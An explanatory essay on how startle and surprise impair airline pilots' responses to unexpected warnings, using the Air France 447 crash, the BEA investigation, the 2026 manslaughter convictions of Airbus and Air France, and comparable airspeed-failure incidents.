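# How startle and surprise affect pilots' responses to unexpected automation warnings

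## What startle and surprise are, and how they could impair a pilot

Startle and surprise are two reactions that can disrupt a pilot's response to an emergency. Startle is a fast, involuntary physical and emotional reaction to a sudden, intense or threatening stimulus, such as a pistol shot. Surprise is the reaction to a mismatch between what a person expected and what is happening. Airline pilots practise emergencies in simulators, where they usually know roughly what to expect. When the same warning sounds on an ordinary flight, some respond later or less correctly than they did in practice, and investigators and psychologists often attribute this to startle and surprise. Interest in these reactions grew after the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. European and American regulators have since added both to their framework for upset recovery training, which teaches pilots to prevent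 and recover from stalls and extreme attitudes.

How pilots should be trained depends on whether startle or surprise is the main cause of impairment. If it is startle, trainers could teach pilots to relax, or expose them to startling events until they react less strongly, as Landman (2019) points out in *Managing startle and surprise in the cockpit*. If it is surprise, pilots need help making sense of situations that seem to have no explanation. Landman's doctoral project at Delft University of Technology began in 2015 under a title about inducing startle in flight crews, but its focus later moved to surprise.

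### Startle without surprise, surprise without startle

Pilots tend to use "startle" and "surprise" interchangeably. The difference is clearest when one reaction occurs without the other, and Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, designed simulator flights around such cases. In one, a bright flash and a loud clap of thunder go off around the cockpit during a night flight. This can startle pilots without surprising them, because the weather report included thunderstorms. In another, the main flight display turns black without any loud noise. The aircraft flies on as before and a backup display still works, but the pilot is surprised and has to wonder why the screen went black. An autopilot that suddenly shuts off can startle and surprise a pilot at once, as Inside Science noted in an article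 on the Delft research.

Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues (2023) write in *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* that the absence of an expected signal can surprise someone, whereas startle needs a stimulus. A person may also feel a jolt on suddenly realising that something is badly wrong, with no outside trigger. Landman leaves open whether that is a true startle or just a quick rise in stress.

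The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) blurs the distinction between startle and surprise by making a violated expectation part of startle. Its *Stall Prevention and Recovery Training* (2017) defines startle as the automatic reflex, with a jump in heart rate and blood pressure, that follows a sudden and intense event the pilot did not expect. Landman disagrees, and the evidence seems to support Landman. Unexpectedness makes a startle stronger, but people who know that a loud noise is coming still flinch, and scares in films work best after a slow build-up of tension. *Startle Reflex*, an article in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, defines startle more narrowly, as an episode in which the pilot stops making conscious decisions and acts irrationally. It describes such episodes as extremely rare and surprise as common. That may be right, but ordinary flinching, which is closer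 to what the psychologists study, is not necessarily rare too.

Surprise can be useful, and most surprises in the cockpit are inconsequential. In *Surprise*, Reisenzein, Meyer and Niepel (2012) attribute surprise to an evolved mechanism that detects when new information conflicts with a person's schemas, the organised knowledge of how things normally go, and then starts the process of adapting to the discrepancy. They distinguish surprise from startle and from the orienting reaction, the turn of attention towards anything new or significant. Psychologists still disagree about whether surprise is an emotion.

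### From the flinch to the stress response

The first measurable signs of a startle appear 10 to 20 milliseconds after the stimulus, and the reflex typically comes within about 100 milliseconds. According to Chen and colleagues, the eyes blink, the face grimaces, the shoulders rise, the elbows bend and the fingers curl, among other reactions. The person also momentarily stops what they were doing. The reflex does not involve thought. Martin, Murray and Bates write in *Startle, Freeze and Denial* that it can begin after 14 milliseconds, while a person needs more than 500 milliseconds to process a new stimulus cognitively.

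The gap exists because the brain processes the stimulus twice. The amygdala, a deep brain structure central to emotion, makes a quick, crude estimate of threat and triggers the reflex through the brainstem. The same signal also travels to the cortex, which analyses it more thoroughly but later. The arousal fades if that analysis finds no danger, but if the danger looks real, the fight-or-flight response develops. Adrenaline and noradrenaline enter the blood, followed later by cortisol. The heart and breathing quicken, the pupils widen and the palms sweat.

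This longer stage probably matters more for flying than the flinch. Stress weakens deliberate control of attention and strengthens the pull of whatever stands out, so a stressed pilot has more trouble keeping to a plan and is more easily distracted by a flashing light. Martin and colleagues put the mental and manual impairment after a strong startle at up to 30 seconds, and Diarra and colleagues put it at 30 to 60 seconds.

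Surprise follows a different time course from startle. The wider the gap between what the person expected and what happened, the longer the reassessment takes, and surprise lasts longer if the person has to revise those expectations. This account gives no upper limit on how long surprise might last.

### Stalls, airspeed and the two pilots

A wing produces lift by meeting the oncoming air at a small angle, called the angle of attack. Lift increases with this angle up to a critical point. Beyond it, the air no longer follows the wing's upper surface, lift falls and the aircraft sinks. This is a stall, which is unrelated to an engine stopping. Stalls depend directly on angle of attack, not airspeed, as the FAA's *Airplane Flying Handbook* explains. Speed matters indirectly, because a slower wing needs a larger angle to carry the same weight. The margin is small at high altitude. In an Airbus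 A330 cruising at Mach 0.8, or eight-tenths of the speed of sound, the normal angle of attack is only about 1.5 degrees below the one that triggers the stall warning, a margin equivalent to losing about 40 knots.

The stall warning comes before the full stall. Depending on the aircraft, it may be a synthetic voice, another sound, or a stick shaker, which rattles the control column. The pilot should then disconnect the autopilot and automatic thrust, immediately lower the nose to reduce the angle of attack, and only then level the wings, adjust the thrust and return to the intended path. This order matters because at a high angle of attack the engines may not get enough air for extra thrust to help. Lowering the nose also means losing height, often several thousand feet at cruising altitude, and the pilot has to accept this even if the aircraft is already sinking. The FAA has dropped the older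 training practice of rewarding pilots for losing as little height as possible and for going straight to full thrust.

Airspeed comes from pitot probes, small forward-facing tubes on the outside of the fuselage. Air rams into the tube, and a sensor reads the total pressure there. Other sensors read the static pressure, that of the surrounding air. The faster the aircraft, the larger the difference between the two. At low speeds the relation is simple:

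v = √(2(p_total − p_static) / ρ)

where v is the airspeed and ρ is the density of the air; at airliner speeds the computers also have to allow for the compression of the air. The probes have heaters, but ice crystals can collect in a tube faster than the heater clears them. The total pressure reading then sinks towards the static one, and the computed speed falls although the aircraft has not slowed down. For an A330 at 35,000 feet, a blockage of this sort could take the displayed speed from 272 knots to 97 and the displayed altitude down by about 300 feet. It usually clears in a minute or two.

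The A330 has three independent speed channels, and its computers compare them. If one channel strays from the other two, the computers discard it. If the remaining two also disagree, there is no majority to show which value is right. The autopilot needs at least two valid sources, so it disconnects, with a "cavalry charge" sound and a warning light, and so does the automatic thrust. At the same time, the flight controls can switch to a mode with fewer protections. In the normal mode, the computers keep the angle of attack below the stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. In the reduced mode, that limit is gone and only the stall warning remains. A single icing event can therefore leave the pilots flying by hand, unsure of their speed and without their best safeguard against a stall.

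The pilot flying has the controls, while the pilot monitoring checks the instruments and the other pilot's actions and handles tasks such as the radio. Having a second pilot should provide some defence against startle. According to SKYbrary, there is no known documented case in which both pilots seem to have reacted in the same irrational way at the same time, and the pilot flying is usually the one affected. But the other pilot, who has probably been surprised too, must recognise what is happening and take over quickly, perhaps from a more senior colleague.

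### Frames and reframing

In 2017 Landman and four colleagues brought the research on startle and surprise together in one conceptual model, which Landman's thesis reprints with small changes. The model combines a theory of surprise from general psychology, the psychologist Ulric Neisser's perceptual cycle, a theory by Gary Klein and others of how people make sense of events, and the literature on startle and acute stress.

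The core of the model is a loop in which the pilot perceives something, appraises it, acts, and perceives what the action has changed. Appraisal may be fast and automatic or slow and effortful. In the case of the iced pitot probe, the pilot perceives the indicated speed dropping from 272 knots to 97.

How the pilot interprets this depends on the active frame. A frame is a mental picture of the situation, such as a story or map, that ties separate observations together and helps a person interpret new information. If the frame is "we are losing speed", the pilot believes the reading of 97 knots and lowers the nose or adds power. If the frame is "the speed reading is false", the pilot takes the same reading as a sign of a fault, and the sensible response is to hold the attitude and thrust that kept the aircraft level a minute ago. People build frames from experience and store them in memory,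 where a familiar situation can activate them. Frames also direct attention, which is why skilled people are so quick. Expert chess players, for example, can take in a position at a glance if the pieces are arranged as they might be in a real game.

In the loop, a stimulus that seems threatening enough on fast appraisal triggers the startle response, draws attention to its source and raises stress. If there is an obvious explanation, such as lightning in a storm, the loop continues much as before.

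In this model, a pilot is surprised when the mismatch between an observation and the active frame, the pilot's current picture of the situation, is large enough to cross a threshold. Pilots miss smaller mismatches, which is a form of confirmation bias. Once surprised, the pilot begins a slow appraisal and may decide that the observation was a misreading and keep the frame, or add detail to the frame until it accounts for the observation. If neither works, the pilot has to reframe, which means replacing the frame with one that fits the evidence. When reframing works, the confusing readings make sense and the right action becomes obvious. The model includes a second threshold for reframing because people tend to avoid concluding that their whole picture is wrong.

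Reframing can also go wrong after it starts. The pilot may switch to another frame that does not fit, perhaps because it was the easiest to recall. Or the pilot may lose the old frame without finding a new one, no longer see how the readings relate to each other, and react to them one by one instead of planning ahead.

In Landman's model, stress impairs slow appraisal and reframing. Startle raises stress, and so does surprise when the task suddenly becomes more demanding just as the pilot realises that their current picture of the situation is inadequate. Under stress, people have less working memory, find it harder to switch between complex tasks and ignore irrelevant information, and prefer familiar and simple solutions. The 2017 version of the model also showed stress affecting perception and fast appraisal. Landman later removed those links to emphasise how stress affects someone who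 has just been surprised, and suggests that it might be better to show stress as weakening the influence of frames on everything else in the model.

On this account, the underlying problem is that the pilot has the wrong frame, and stress can make it worse but need not come first. Landman argues this against the view, common in pilot training, that emotion "hijacks" the rational brain. A method that only calms the pilot may leave the pilot confused, and then the stress comes back. Results are mixed on whether experience helps in the studies that Landman reviews. Experience should supply more and better frames, and some studies found that expertise made pilots more flexible in unfamiliar scenarios. Others found no benefit or a slight disadvantage, possibly because long experience of normal flights makes frames rigid.

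The model has unresolved problems, and Landman admits several of them. "Frame" covers both a belief about the moment (the aircraft is banking left) and lasting knowledge (how to manage uneven thrust), and the thesis uses "reframing" for both small adjustments to a frame and its complete replacement. A more serious worry is that the diagram contains no quantities. Because it gives no value for either threshold, one could fit almost any accident to it afterwards. The model is more useful for predicting whether performance should improve or worsen when an experimenter changes what the pilot expects.

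### Fear-potentiated startle

Martin, Murray and colleagues (2015) argue in *Fear-Potentiated Startle* that threat amplifies the effects of startle and significantly impairs thinking, which could help explain poor performance after an unexpected critical event.

The term comes from laboratory experiments in which researchers pair a light with an electric shock until an animal fears the light. The animal then startles more strongly when the light is on. An encyclopedia entry, also titled *Fear-Potentiated Startle*, reports that researchers stimulated successive points along the reflex pathway and found that fear acts on one relay in the brainstem, which has a direct connection from the amygdala. Chemical lesions of the amygdala blocked fear's effect on startle.

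Aviation researchers use the term more loosely. Martin, Murray and colleagues (2016), in *A Flight Simulator Study of the Impairment Effects of Startle on Pilots*, apply it to a startling stimulus in conditions that the person judges harmful or threatening, where the stimulus starts or worsens the stress response, particularly if the threat persists. Diarra and colleagues treat it as another name for acute stress. Research showing a stronger flinch in animals therefore does not by itself establish that a pilot will reason worse, but the inference is plausible. After a false alarm, the arousal fades because the cortex detects no threat. In a real emergency, the aircraft is still in trouble after the initial startle, so the stress is likely to keep building.

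Threat may also keep a pilot from acting. Martin and colleagues draw on an account by the stress researchers Richard Lazarus and Susan Folkman, in which a person first judges how bad the situation is and then what can be done about it. A pilot who sees a remedy will usually work on the problem, but one who sees none may freeze, or may cope with the emotion instead by failing to take in the threatening information (denial). Martin and colleagues concede that accident data cannot show whether denial occurred.

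The two accounts overlap a good deal, but they lead to different predictions about a calm pilot who has misunderstood the situation. If threat causes the impairment, it should be worst after loud, frightening events and ease as arousal subsides. If a mismatched frame causes it, errors should also follow subtle failures that frighten nobody, and may well continue after a frightened pilot's heart rate has settled.

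### Three predictions

Together, the two accounts predict that pilots who get an unexpected warning will act later, more often do the wrong thing first, and sometimes keep misunderstanding the situation. Each effect needs its own test, because a pilot can show any one without the others.

Startle and surprise should delay a pilot's response, because startle interrupts what the pilot is doing and surprise requires slow appraisal before action. Researchers can measure this by comparing the time from the warning to the first relevant control input in pilots who expect the event and pilots who do not. The flinch alone could account for only a small part of the delay. A delay of many seconds would suggest that the pilot is still working out what the warning means, or has not registered it. This prediction could be wrong, since stress also prepares the body to act, and Chen and colleagues note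 that earlier studies of startle gave mixed results.

A pilot with an unsuitable frame may take the wrong first action immediately and confidently, for instance by pulling the nose up because the aircraft is sinking. Average reaction times would then be short despite the error, so an experimenter has to score what the pilot did, and in what order, against the recovery procedure. In a stall, that means checking whether the pilot lowered the nose before levelling the wings.

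A pilot's first action may be right out of habit or luck, so a lasting failure to reframe can be identified only by whether the pilot's later actions change as contrary evidence builds up. If the impairment from a single startle fades within 30 to 60 seconds, something else must explain why a pilot still misunderstands the situation after several minutes. Either the continuing threat has kept the pilot's stress high, or the pilot is stuck in the wrong frame. To tell these apart, researchers would have to track the pilot's stress and understanding together, and a flight data recorder captures neither.

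## The crash of Air France 447

Air France flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. Less than four hours later, the aircraft, an Airbus A330, stalled and fell into the Atlantic, killing everyone on board. None of its three pilots had identified the stall. A search team recovered the flight recorders from a depth of 3,900 metres in May 2011. The French accident investigation bureau (BEA) then reconstructed the last minutes of the flight almost second by second in its *Final Report* (2012).

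The recorders showed what the pilots had done but not why, so the bureau set up a human-factors group that included pilots, a doctor and a specialist in cognitive science. The group asked whether another crew in the same situation would probably have responded similarly. If so, the remedy had to change something all crews share, such as the cockpit or the training.

### The crew before the failure

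Three pilots shared the flight so that each could rest. The captain, who was 58 and had almost 11,000 flying hours, left the cockpit at about 2:02 (all times are UTC), as the aircraft was starting to cross the intertropical convergence zone, a belt of storms near the equator. The pilot flying, in the right seat, was 32 and had 2,936 hours. The pilot monitoring, in the left seat, was 37, had more than twice as many hours and held a management post at the airline's operations centre. The captain had implicitly left the less experienced copilot in charge, but the other soon took the lead without either of them saying so.

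The pilot flying was already uneasy. He suggested several times that they climb out of the cloud, but the air was too warm for the aircraft to climb far. The BEA detects some anxiety in his insistence and notes that the captain never gave him a clear decision. There was a smell of ozone, which he did not seem to recognise, and ice crystals were hitting the aircraft, but the turbulence was only light. At 2:08 the copilots turned about 12 degrees left, probably to avoid weather on the radar, and slowed slightly.

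This matters for the startle explanation because Martin and colleagues would expect a pilot who already feels threatened to react more strongly to a sudden alarm, and because this pilot already had a plan to climb before anything went wrong.

### From the disconnection to the second stall warning

At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected with its usual alarm, and the automatic thrust disconnected within seconds. Ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot probes. A sideways gust rolled the aircraft 8.4 degrees to the right in two seconds. The pilot flying said "I have the controls" and moved his stick to the left and back.

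On the left display, the speed fell from about 275 knots to 60. The recorder did not store the speed on the right display, the one in front of the pilot flying, so the BEA inferred it from other data. It probably dropped within two seconds of the autopilot disconnecting, and the displayed altitude also dropped by about 330 feet. The aircraft had hardly descended, but the instruments may have made it look as though it had, and gently pulling back on the stick would have been a natural correction.

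The pilot flying would have done best to level the wings, keep the nose at its cruising attitude of about 2.5 degrees up, and do little else. In a simulation without any input from him, the aircraft gradually rolled further, but its pitch and altitude changed little. After levelling the wings, the crew could have turned to the procedure for unreliable airspeed, in which pilots switch off the automatic systems, including the flight director (described below), and set pitch and thrust from a table that doesn't require a speed reading.

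The pilot flying moved the stick from side to side almost to its limits and raised the nose to 11 degrees in ten seconds. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute. The engines could not sustain such a climb at cruising altitude, so the aircraft lost speed.

The pull also set off the stall warning, but only twice, at 2:10:10 and 2:10:13, for a second or less each time. The warning should have continued until about 2:10:15 and then sounded again for two more seconds. It probably cut out because the angle of attack that triggers it increases as the measured Mach number falls. With all three probes iced, every Mach reading was far too low, so the computers raised the threshold to about 10 degrees, well above the aircraft's actual angle of attack. The pilot monitoring asked "What is that?", possibly in response to the warning. The BEA thinks he probably heard it and found it irrelevant.

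At 2:10:16, eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the co-pilot who was not flying said "we've lost the speeds" and then mentioned the reduced flight-control mode. He had identified the failure but did not connect it with the procedure written for it. He turned to the ECAM, the screen on which an Airbus lists faults and often the actions to take, and read out its messages in a disorganised way. The messages listed the loss of the autopilot, the automatic thrust and the normal control mode. None listed unreliable speeds, although a monitor designed to react to the icing of several probes had triggered the switch to the reduced mode. The screen showed a maximum speed, 330 knots or Mach 0.82, but no minimum.

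The pilot monitoring then noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to descend. The pilot flying agreed and pushed the nose down, but not far enough to stop climbing. The pilot monitoring's instruction was correct but imprecise, because he gave no target altitude or pitch angle. Pushing the nose down further at this point would have kept the aircraft from stalling.

Another instrument, the flight director, was now indicating the opposite. It is a pair of crossbars on each pilot's main display that show which way to steer to meet a chosen target. The bars vanish when the computers lack two valid speed sources and return by themselves when two sources agree again. On this flight they came and went several times, because nobody had switched them off. When they returned at 2:10:26, their target had changed from the cruising altitude to a climb of 6,000 feet per minute, close to the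 aircraft's actual climb rate. From 2:10:47 the target was a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. The horizontal bar at first indicated that the nose should be lower, and later that it should be higher. The BEA thinks the pilot flying probably tried to follow it. That could help explain why he kept pulling, but not why he started, because during his first pull the bars were either absent or still set to the cruising altitude.

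The cockpit was also very noisy. An altitude alert called the C-chord began to sound once the aircraft had left its selected altitude. In the 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnection and the second stall warning, it sounded for 34 seconds, 31 of them without a break. The stall warning sounded for about two seconds. To silence the altitude alert, a pilot had to press an unlit button. At 2:10:47 one of the pilots pressed the lit button next to it, which cancelled something else. This may have been a reflex or a failed attempt to stop the noise.

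The left display began showing the correct speed again at 2:10:36. It read 223 knots, about 50 knots less than before the climb. The right display was about to recover when the pilot monitoring, trying to help, switched it to another source that was still iced, which left his colleague without a correct airspeed reading for longer. By 2:10:49 the roll was under control, the nose was pitched up a little above 6 degrees and the angle of attack was just under 5 degrees. The aircraft was climbing through about 37,500 feet and losing speed, but it had not stalled, and the pilots still had time to lower the nose and descend. The pilot monitoring had run out of ideas and began calling the captain.

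### From the second warning to the sea

At 2:10:51 the stall warning started again, this time sounding continuously for 54 seconds, with a synthetic voice repeating "Stall, stall" and a cricket-like sound. The pilot flying set full thrust and pulled the nose up. Two seconds later the airframe probably began to buffet, or shake from disturbed air over the wing. Within another four seconds the buffet had probably reached the level that test pilots treat as a signal to stop.

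Only lowering the nose and descending could have restored normal flight. Full thrust was not enough, because the drag at such a high angle of attack was too great for the aircraft to accelerate. The aircraft rose to about 38,000 feet and then began to fall, with its pitch and angle of attack both at 16 degrees. The adjustable tail surface that trims the aircraft moved from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up in about a minute and stayed there.

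By about 2:11:06 the original failure was over, and all three speed displays were working and agreed on about 185 knots. The crew had correct speeds and a correct stall warning, but the pilot flying kept pulling back on the sidestick. At around 2:11:38 he said that he had no control of the aircraft at all. The pilot monitoring announced that he was taking over, but the pilot flying took control back almost at once without saying so.

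The captain returned at 2:11:42, 97 seconds after the disconnection. Within seconds the stall warning stopped, although the stall had become much worse. The angle of attack was now above 40 degrees and the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute.

The stall warning stopped because the computers had rejected the angle-of-attack readings it depends on. Small vanes on the fuselage measure this angle, but they need enough airflow to do so properly. To prevent false alarms, the computers reject the vane readings when all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots. Flight 447 was in such a deep stall that the air met the aircraft from far below, and the forward-facing pitot probes registered very little speed.

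The same logic made the stall warning return when the situation improved. If a pilot pushed the nose down, the angle of attack fell, the measured speed rose above 60 knots and the warning started again. A pilot who did not know the rule could think that pushing had caused the stall. Something like this happened after about 2:12:17, when the pilot flying pushed the stick forward and the warning came back. How far it misled him is uncertain. The BEA counted ten restarts after 2:11:45 but linked only two of them to his inputs. It says the stopping and starting certainly helped to confuse the captain.

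When the captain returned, the aircraft was near the altitude at which he had left it, but its nose was high, its engines were close to full power and it was descending fast. The copilots told him they had lost control, and one said they had tried everything. He would have needed to ask what had happened and in what order, but there was no time. The crew still needed to push the nose down, now much further and for much longer. At 2:12, as the aircraft fell through 31,500 feet, only a very determined crew that understood the situation could perhaps have recovered. The pilot flying instead said he had the impression that they had speed, closed the throttles and tried to extend the speedbrakes.

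Shortly after 2:13:32 both pilots were moving their sticks at the same time, and the pilot flying handed over the controls. The ground-proximity alarm sounded at 2:14:17. The recordings ended at 2:14:28, with the nose still 16 degrees above the horizon.

### How much startle can explain

The crew responded quickly. The pilot flying took the controls and moved the stick almost immediately, and his colleague named the failure within eleven seconds. But the first stick input was far too large, and the crew then failed for more than four minutes to understand the aircraft's condition.

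The BEA attributes the size of the initial pull to "the startle effect and the emotional shock" of the autopilot disconnection, made worse by the pilots' lack of practice at high altitude and the unfamiliar behaviour of the controls. It adds that surprise was natural and not peculiar to this crew, citing a 2003 flight by the airline TAM whose pilots also pulled hard when their autopilot disconnected, though they later pushed when the stall warning sounded.

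Startle or surprise plausibly affected the pilot's response, since the alarm was sudden, it was night, and he was already anxious. Surprise is the safer diagnosis, because the crew clearly did not expect the autopilot to disconnect, whereas the recordings cannot show whether the sound made anyone flinch. Startle also does not explain why he pulled back on the sidestick instead of pushing it forward. Explaining that requires something specific to the situation, such as the false loss of altitude on the display.

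On the continued pulling, the BEA is much more cautious. It says that the persistence of the input is not as easy to understand as the first reaction. Investigators ruled out two mechanical explanations: his seat was properly adjusted, and when he had tested the controls on the ground, his sideways movements had not pulled the stick back. The remaining possibilities are that

- he was concentrating on the roll, the speed or the fault messages and neglected the pitch;
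- surprise and stress led him, more or less consciously, to carry out his earlier plan to climb;
- the clear sky at the edge of the cloud attracted him;
- he was using all his mental capacity to make sense of the failure;
- turbulence masked the effect of his inputs.

Startle or stress may contribute to several of these, but none of them is simply a prolonged startle. The timing also counts against a prolonged startle. Diarra and colleagues give the longest estimate of impairment after a single startle, 60 seconds, which would have ended at 2:11:05, about when the speeds became correct again. The pilot flying still held his stick back for about 30 seconds after the captain returned. This rules out only a single startle at the disconnection. The second stall warning and the shaking could have startled him again, and he had no reason to become less stressed, because the danger was real and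 growing.

The BEA gives particular attention to the possibility that, around the time of the second stall warning, the pilot flying thought the aircraft was going too fast. He reduced thrust just before the warning, and 51 seconds after it began he spoke of having speed and closed the throttles. He had several reasons to think so. The air was noisy, the airframe was shaking, and a trend arrow on the speed display indicated acceleration, probably because the reading had jumped when the probe cleared. The fault screen showed only a maximum speed. Even in normal cruise, the red band for excessive speed sits about ten knots above the current speed, while the lower limit is thirty knots below and barely visible.

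His training supported the same interpretation, because pilots were taught that a "high-speed stall" was as dangerous as an ordinary stall. This fear was misplaced on an A330, because drag rises so steeply beyond the maximum speed that the aircraft can hardly go faster. Even test pilots had never encountered high-speed buffet on it. If a pilot feels buffet in an A330, the aircraft is close to a stall.

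A pilot who thinks he is too fast will pull the nose up and reduce thrust, so the overspeed theory explains much of what this pilot did. But it does not explain why he applied full thrust when the second stall warning began. The BEA concludes that he mixed responses to two opposite conditions. It also suggests that he may have been responding to the stall warning, but with a technique for low altitude. The stall procedure for take-off combined full thrust with a nose-up attitude of 12.5 degrees, and the flight director may have been indicating about the same angle. He later asked whether he really was at full thrust, perhaps because he could not understand why the power was not helping. He may also have thought that the aircraft was still in its normal mode, in which it cannot stall.

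In Landman's terms, "we are too fast", "full power will get us out" and "this aircraft cannot stall" are different frames. He may instead have had no stable frame and reacted to each cue as it came. I find it hard to tell from the recordings which explanation is right, and the investigators did not choose one.

The captain's failure to identify the stall is some of the best evidence against startle as the main cause, because he was not in the cockpit when the autopilot disconnected and so could not have been startled there by that alarm. The comparison with the two copilots is imperfect, since he arrived in the middle of an emergency, with both of them distressed, just as the stall warning, the most useful alarm, stopped. Still, his failure shows that a pilot could misread this situation without having experienced the first shock.

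The copilots never mentioned the second stall warning, so nobody can say whether they noticed it. The BEA cites research in which people under heavy workload fail to notice alarms, especially when a sound conflicts with what they see. It also notes that other crews who met the same failure heard the stall warning and tended to disbelieve it. The copilots' silence is consistent with not hearing the warning, hearing it and thinking it false, or believing it and choosing the wrong remedy. The first would call for a more noticeable alarm, the second for better knowledge of when to trust it, and the third for more practice in recovery.

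It is difficult to infer a mental state from one accident. The recorders stored about 1,300 parameters, which rule out a slow reaction and a badly placed seat as explanations. They also disprove the assumption that a spoken stall warning is enough to make any trained crew lower the nose. But they cannot show how much startle contributed, because there is no second flight on which the same pilots met the same failure while expecting it. Investigators also knew how the flight ended, and it is easy to find a mental state that fits a known outcome.

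### What the pilots had practised

All three pilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed within the previous fifteen months. The captain did it in March 2008, the pilot monitoring in December 2008 and the pilot flying in February 2009, four months before the accident. The simulated flight also took off from Rio, but the BEA's description shows that it otherwise had little in common with the accident flight.

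| | Simulator exercise | Flight 447 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase of flight | Climb shortly after take-off | Cruise at 35,000 feet |
| Speed readings | All three wrong in the same way | Falling and recovering at different moments |
| Alarms | None | Autopilot disconnection, stall warning, altitude alert, many fault messages |
| Flight controls | Normal mode | Reduced protections |
| Pilots' expectation | They knew the exercise was coming | No warning |

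In the simulator, the three speed channels agreed, so the computers detected no fault. The pilots had to notice that the speed did not fit the aircraft's attitude and thrust, and then apply the procedure. Air France pilots told the investigators that the exercise caused little or no surprise and that they expected to have to make the decision. The exercise therefore gave them practice in carrying out the procedure, but little in recognising when they needed it. The crew of flight 447 knew that the speeds were wrong but did not think of the procedure.

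The airline trained its pilots for the failure near the ground because they cannot practise every version of it, and an error at low altitude leaves the least time to recover. But this training may have taught the crew to associate the procedure with danger from terrain. The procedure's immediate actions applied only when the failure endangered the flight, and pilots in cruise could easily think that it did not.

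Their stall training was older and also did not match the conditions they faced. Both copilots had practised the approach to a stall in basic training and then in one or two simulator sessions when they qualified on the smaller A320, in 1998 and 2004. The sessions were at low altitude, and the pilots expected the warning and had prepared their response. Neither the conversion to the A330 nor the regular refresher training repeated them. At low altitude a pilot sees the speed fall well below normal before the warning sounds, which is a poor guide to cruise, where the margin in angle of attack is small. Pilots also had almost no practice flying by hand at high altitude.

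Air France had told its pilots about the icing problem in a November 2008 note. The note described six such events and said that crews had felt no approach to a stall even though the stall warning had sounded. It did not repeat the airspeed procedure. A pilot who remembered the note might well have concluded that a stall warning in these conditions was false, but there is no evidence that this crew did.

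### The court rulings

An accident investigation of this kind does not assign blame, and the criminal case took much longer. Investigating judges dismissed the case against Airbus and Air France in August 2019, but the Paris Court of Appeal's investigating chamber sent it to trial in May 2021, and the trial court acquitted both companies on 17 April 2023 (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026). According to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026), the trial judges found some "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link between it and the accident. Prosecutors appealed ten days after the acquittal.

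On 21 May 2026, after a two-month hearing the previous autumn, the Court of Appeal reversed the acquittal and convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter. It fined each 225,000 euros, the maximum. The appeal judges took the opposite view on causation, the issue that had decided the first trial. In *Les fautes retenues*, a summary of the faults it upheld, the Cour d'appel de Paris says that each one contributed indirectly but certainly to the situation in which the deaths occurred.

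Four of the faults are Airbus's. The first is that the fault display did not show a general message explaining the origin of the failure. The judges held that such a message, shown within seconds, would have allowed the crew to react properly, and that Airbus should have provided one after the earliest incidents involving three probes. Airbus also introduced its later stall recovery procedure only after the accident. The procedure in force in 2009 told pilots to reduce the angle of attack and apply full thrust at the same time, and to expect little loss of height. The court, citing its experts, says the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet.

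The other two faults concern Airbus's response to earlier incidents. The company had kept the failure rated "major", when a rating of "dangerous" would have made it possible to ground the aircraft, and it had been slow to pass on information to airlines. The BEA explains that the "major" rating was based on the existence of a training programme for the procedure. This looks like a weak basis, because the training bore little resemblance to the failure.

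The Cour d'appel de Paris upheld two faults against Air France: missing or unsuitable training, and poor use of its own crews' reports. The airline had received nine such reports between May 2008 and March 2009. In April 2009 it decided to replace the probes on its whole A330 and A340 fleet. The first new probes arrived six days before the accident, but the aircraft that crashed still had the old type.

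The defence had argued that the pilots' errors alone caused the accident and so broke the chain of causation. The court rejected this argument, saying the case file did not support it. Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026) quotes the court as holding the companies "solely and entirely responsible". In *Crash du vol AF447* (2026), the French pilots' union SNPL, a civil party in the case, welcomed the judgment as confirmation that the accident cannot be reduced to an isolated human error.

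The ruling settled a question of legal responsibility rather than psychology, but its finding about the missing message implies that the crew lacked information they would have used. This view has some support, since the pilot monitoring was searching the fault screen for an explanation, and a message there might have led him to the procedure before the aircraft had climbed far. But the crew did not act on a spoken stall warning that lasted 54 seconds, so it is uncertain whether they would have acted on a line of text.

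Both companies are contesting the conviction before the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases. In a statement on the day of the ruling, Airbus (2026) said the decision contradicted the 2019 dismissal, the prosecution's position at the first trial and the acquittal, and that it wanted the legal questions reviewed. Air France pointed out that its criminal liability had been "ruled out twice", according to Newswav's *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter over 2009*. As of early December 2026, the court does not seem to have ruled on either appeal.

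## Other accidents, incident records and pilot surveys

Other crews have lost their airspeed readings in cruise and landed safely, and their responses help show how typical the response on flight 447 was. The BEA studied 13 such flights on the A330 and the closely related A340, from five airlines, for which it had both crew reports and recorded data. It also compared crews' accounts of 17 similar events, two of which were among the first 13, making 28 events in all.

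### The crews who kept flying level

All thirteen flights met turbulence while cruising in cloud between 34,000 and 39,000 feet, and the autopilot disconnected on every one. On twelve flights the controls stayed in a reduced mode until landing. The longest continuous loss of valid speed readings was three minutes and 20 seconds. The crew of flight 447 did not face an unusually severe form of the failure, since the left display was wrong for 29 seconds and the right one for at most 61, and the turbulence was light.

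All thirteen aircraft stayed within the range of speeds and angles at which they could fly normally. Most of the pilots flying held the cruise attitude or descended to gain some margin. Five crews descended deliberately after a stall warning, one of them by 3,500 feet. Apart from these descents, altitudes varied by at most about 1,000 feet.

Yet these crews also made many of the same mistakes as the crew of flight 447. The BEA found no sign that any of them applied the unreliable-airspeed procedure, or even the few actions that pilots are supposed to know by heart. Nobody switched off the flight directors or tried to set the prescribed pitch of 5 degrees. Four crews did not identify the failure as unreliable airspeed. Two thought the angle-of-attack readings disagreed, and the other two considered the speeds erroneous rather than unreliable. That distinction mattered to some crews in the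 larger group, who took the procedure's title literally and thought it covered only doubtful speeds, whereas they were certain theirs were wrong.

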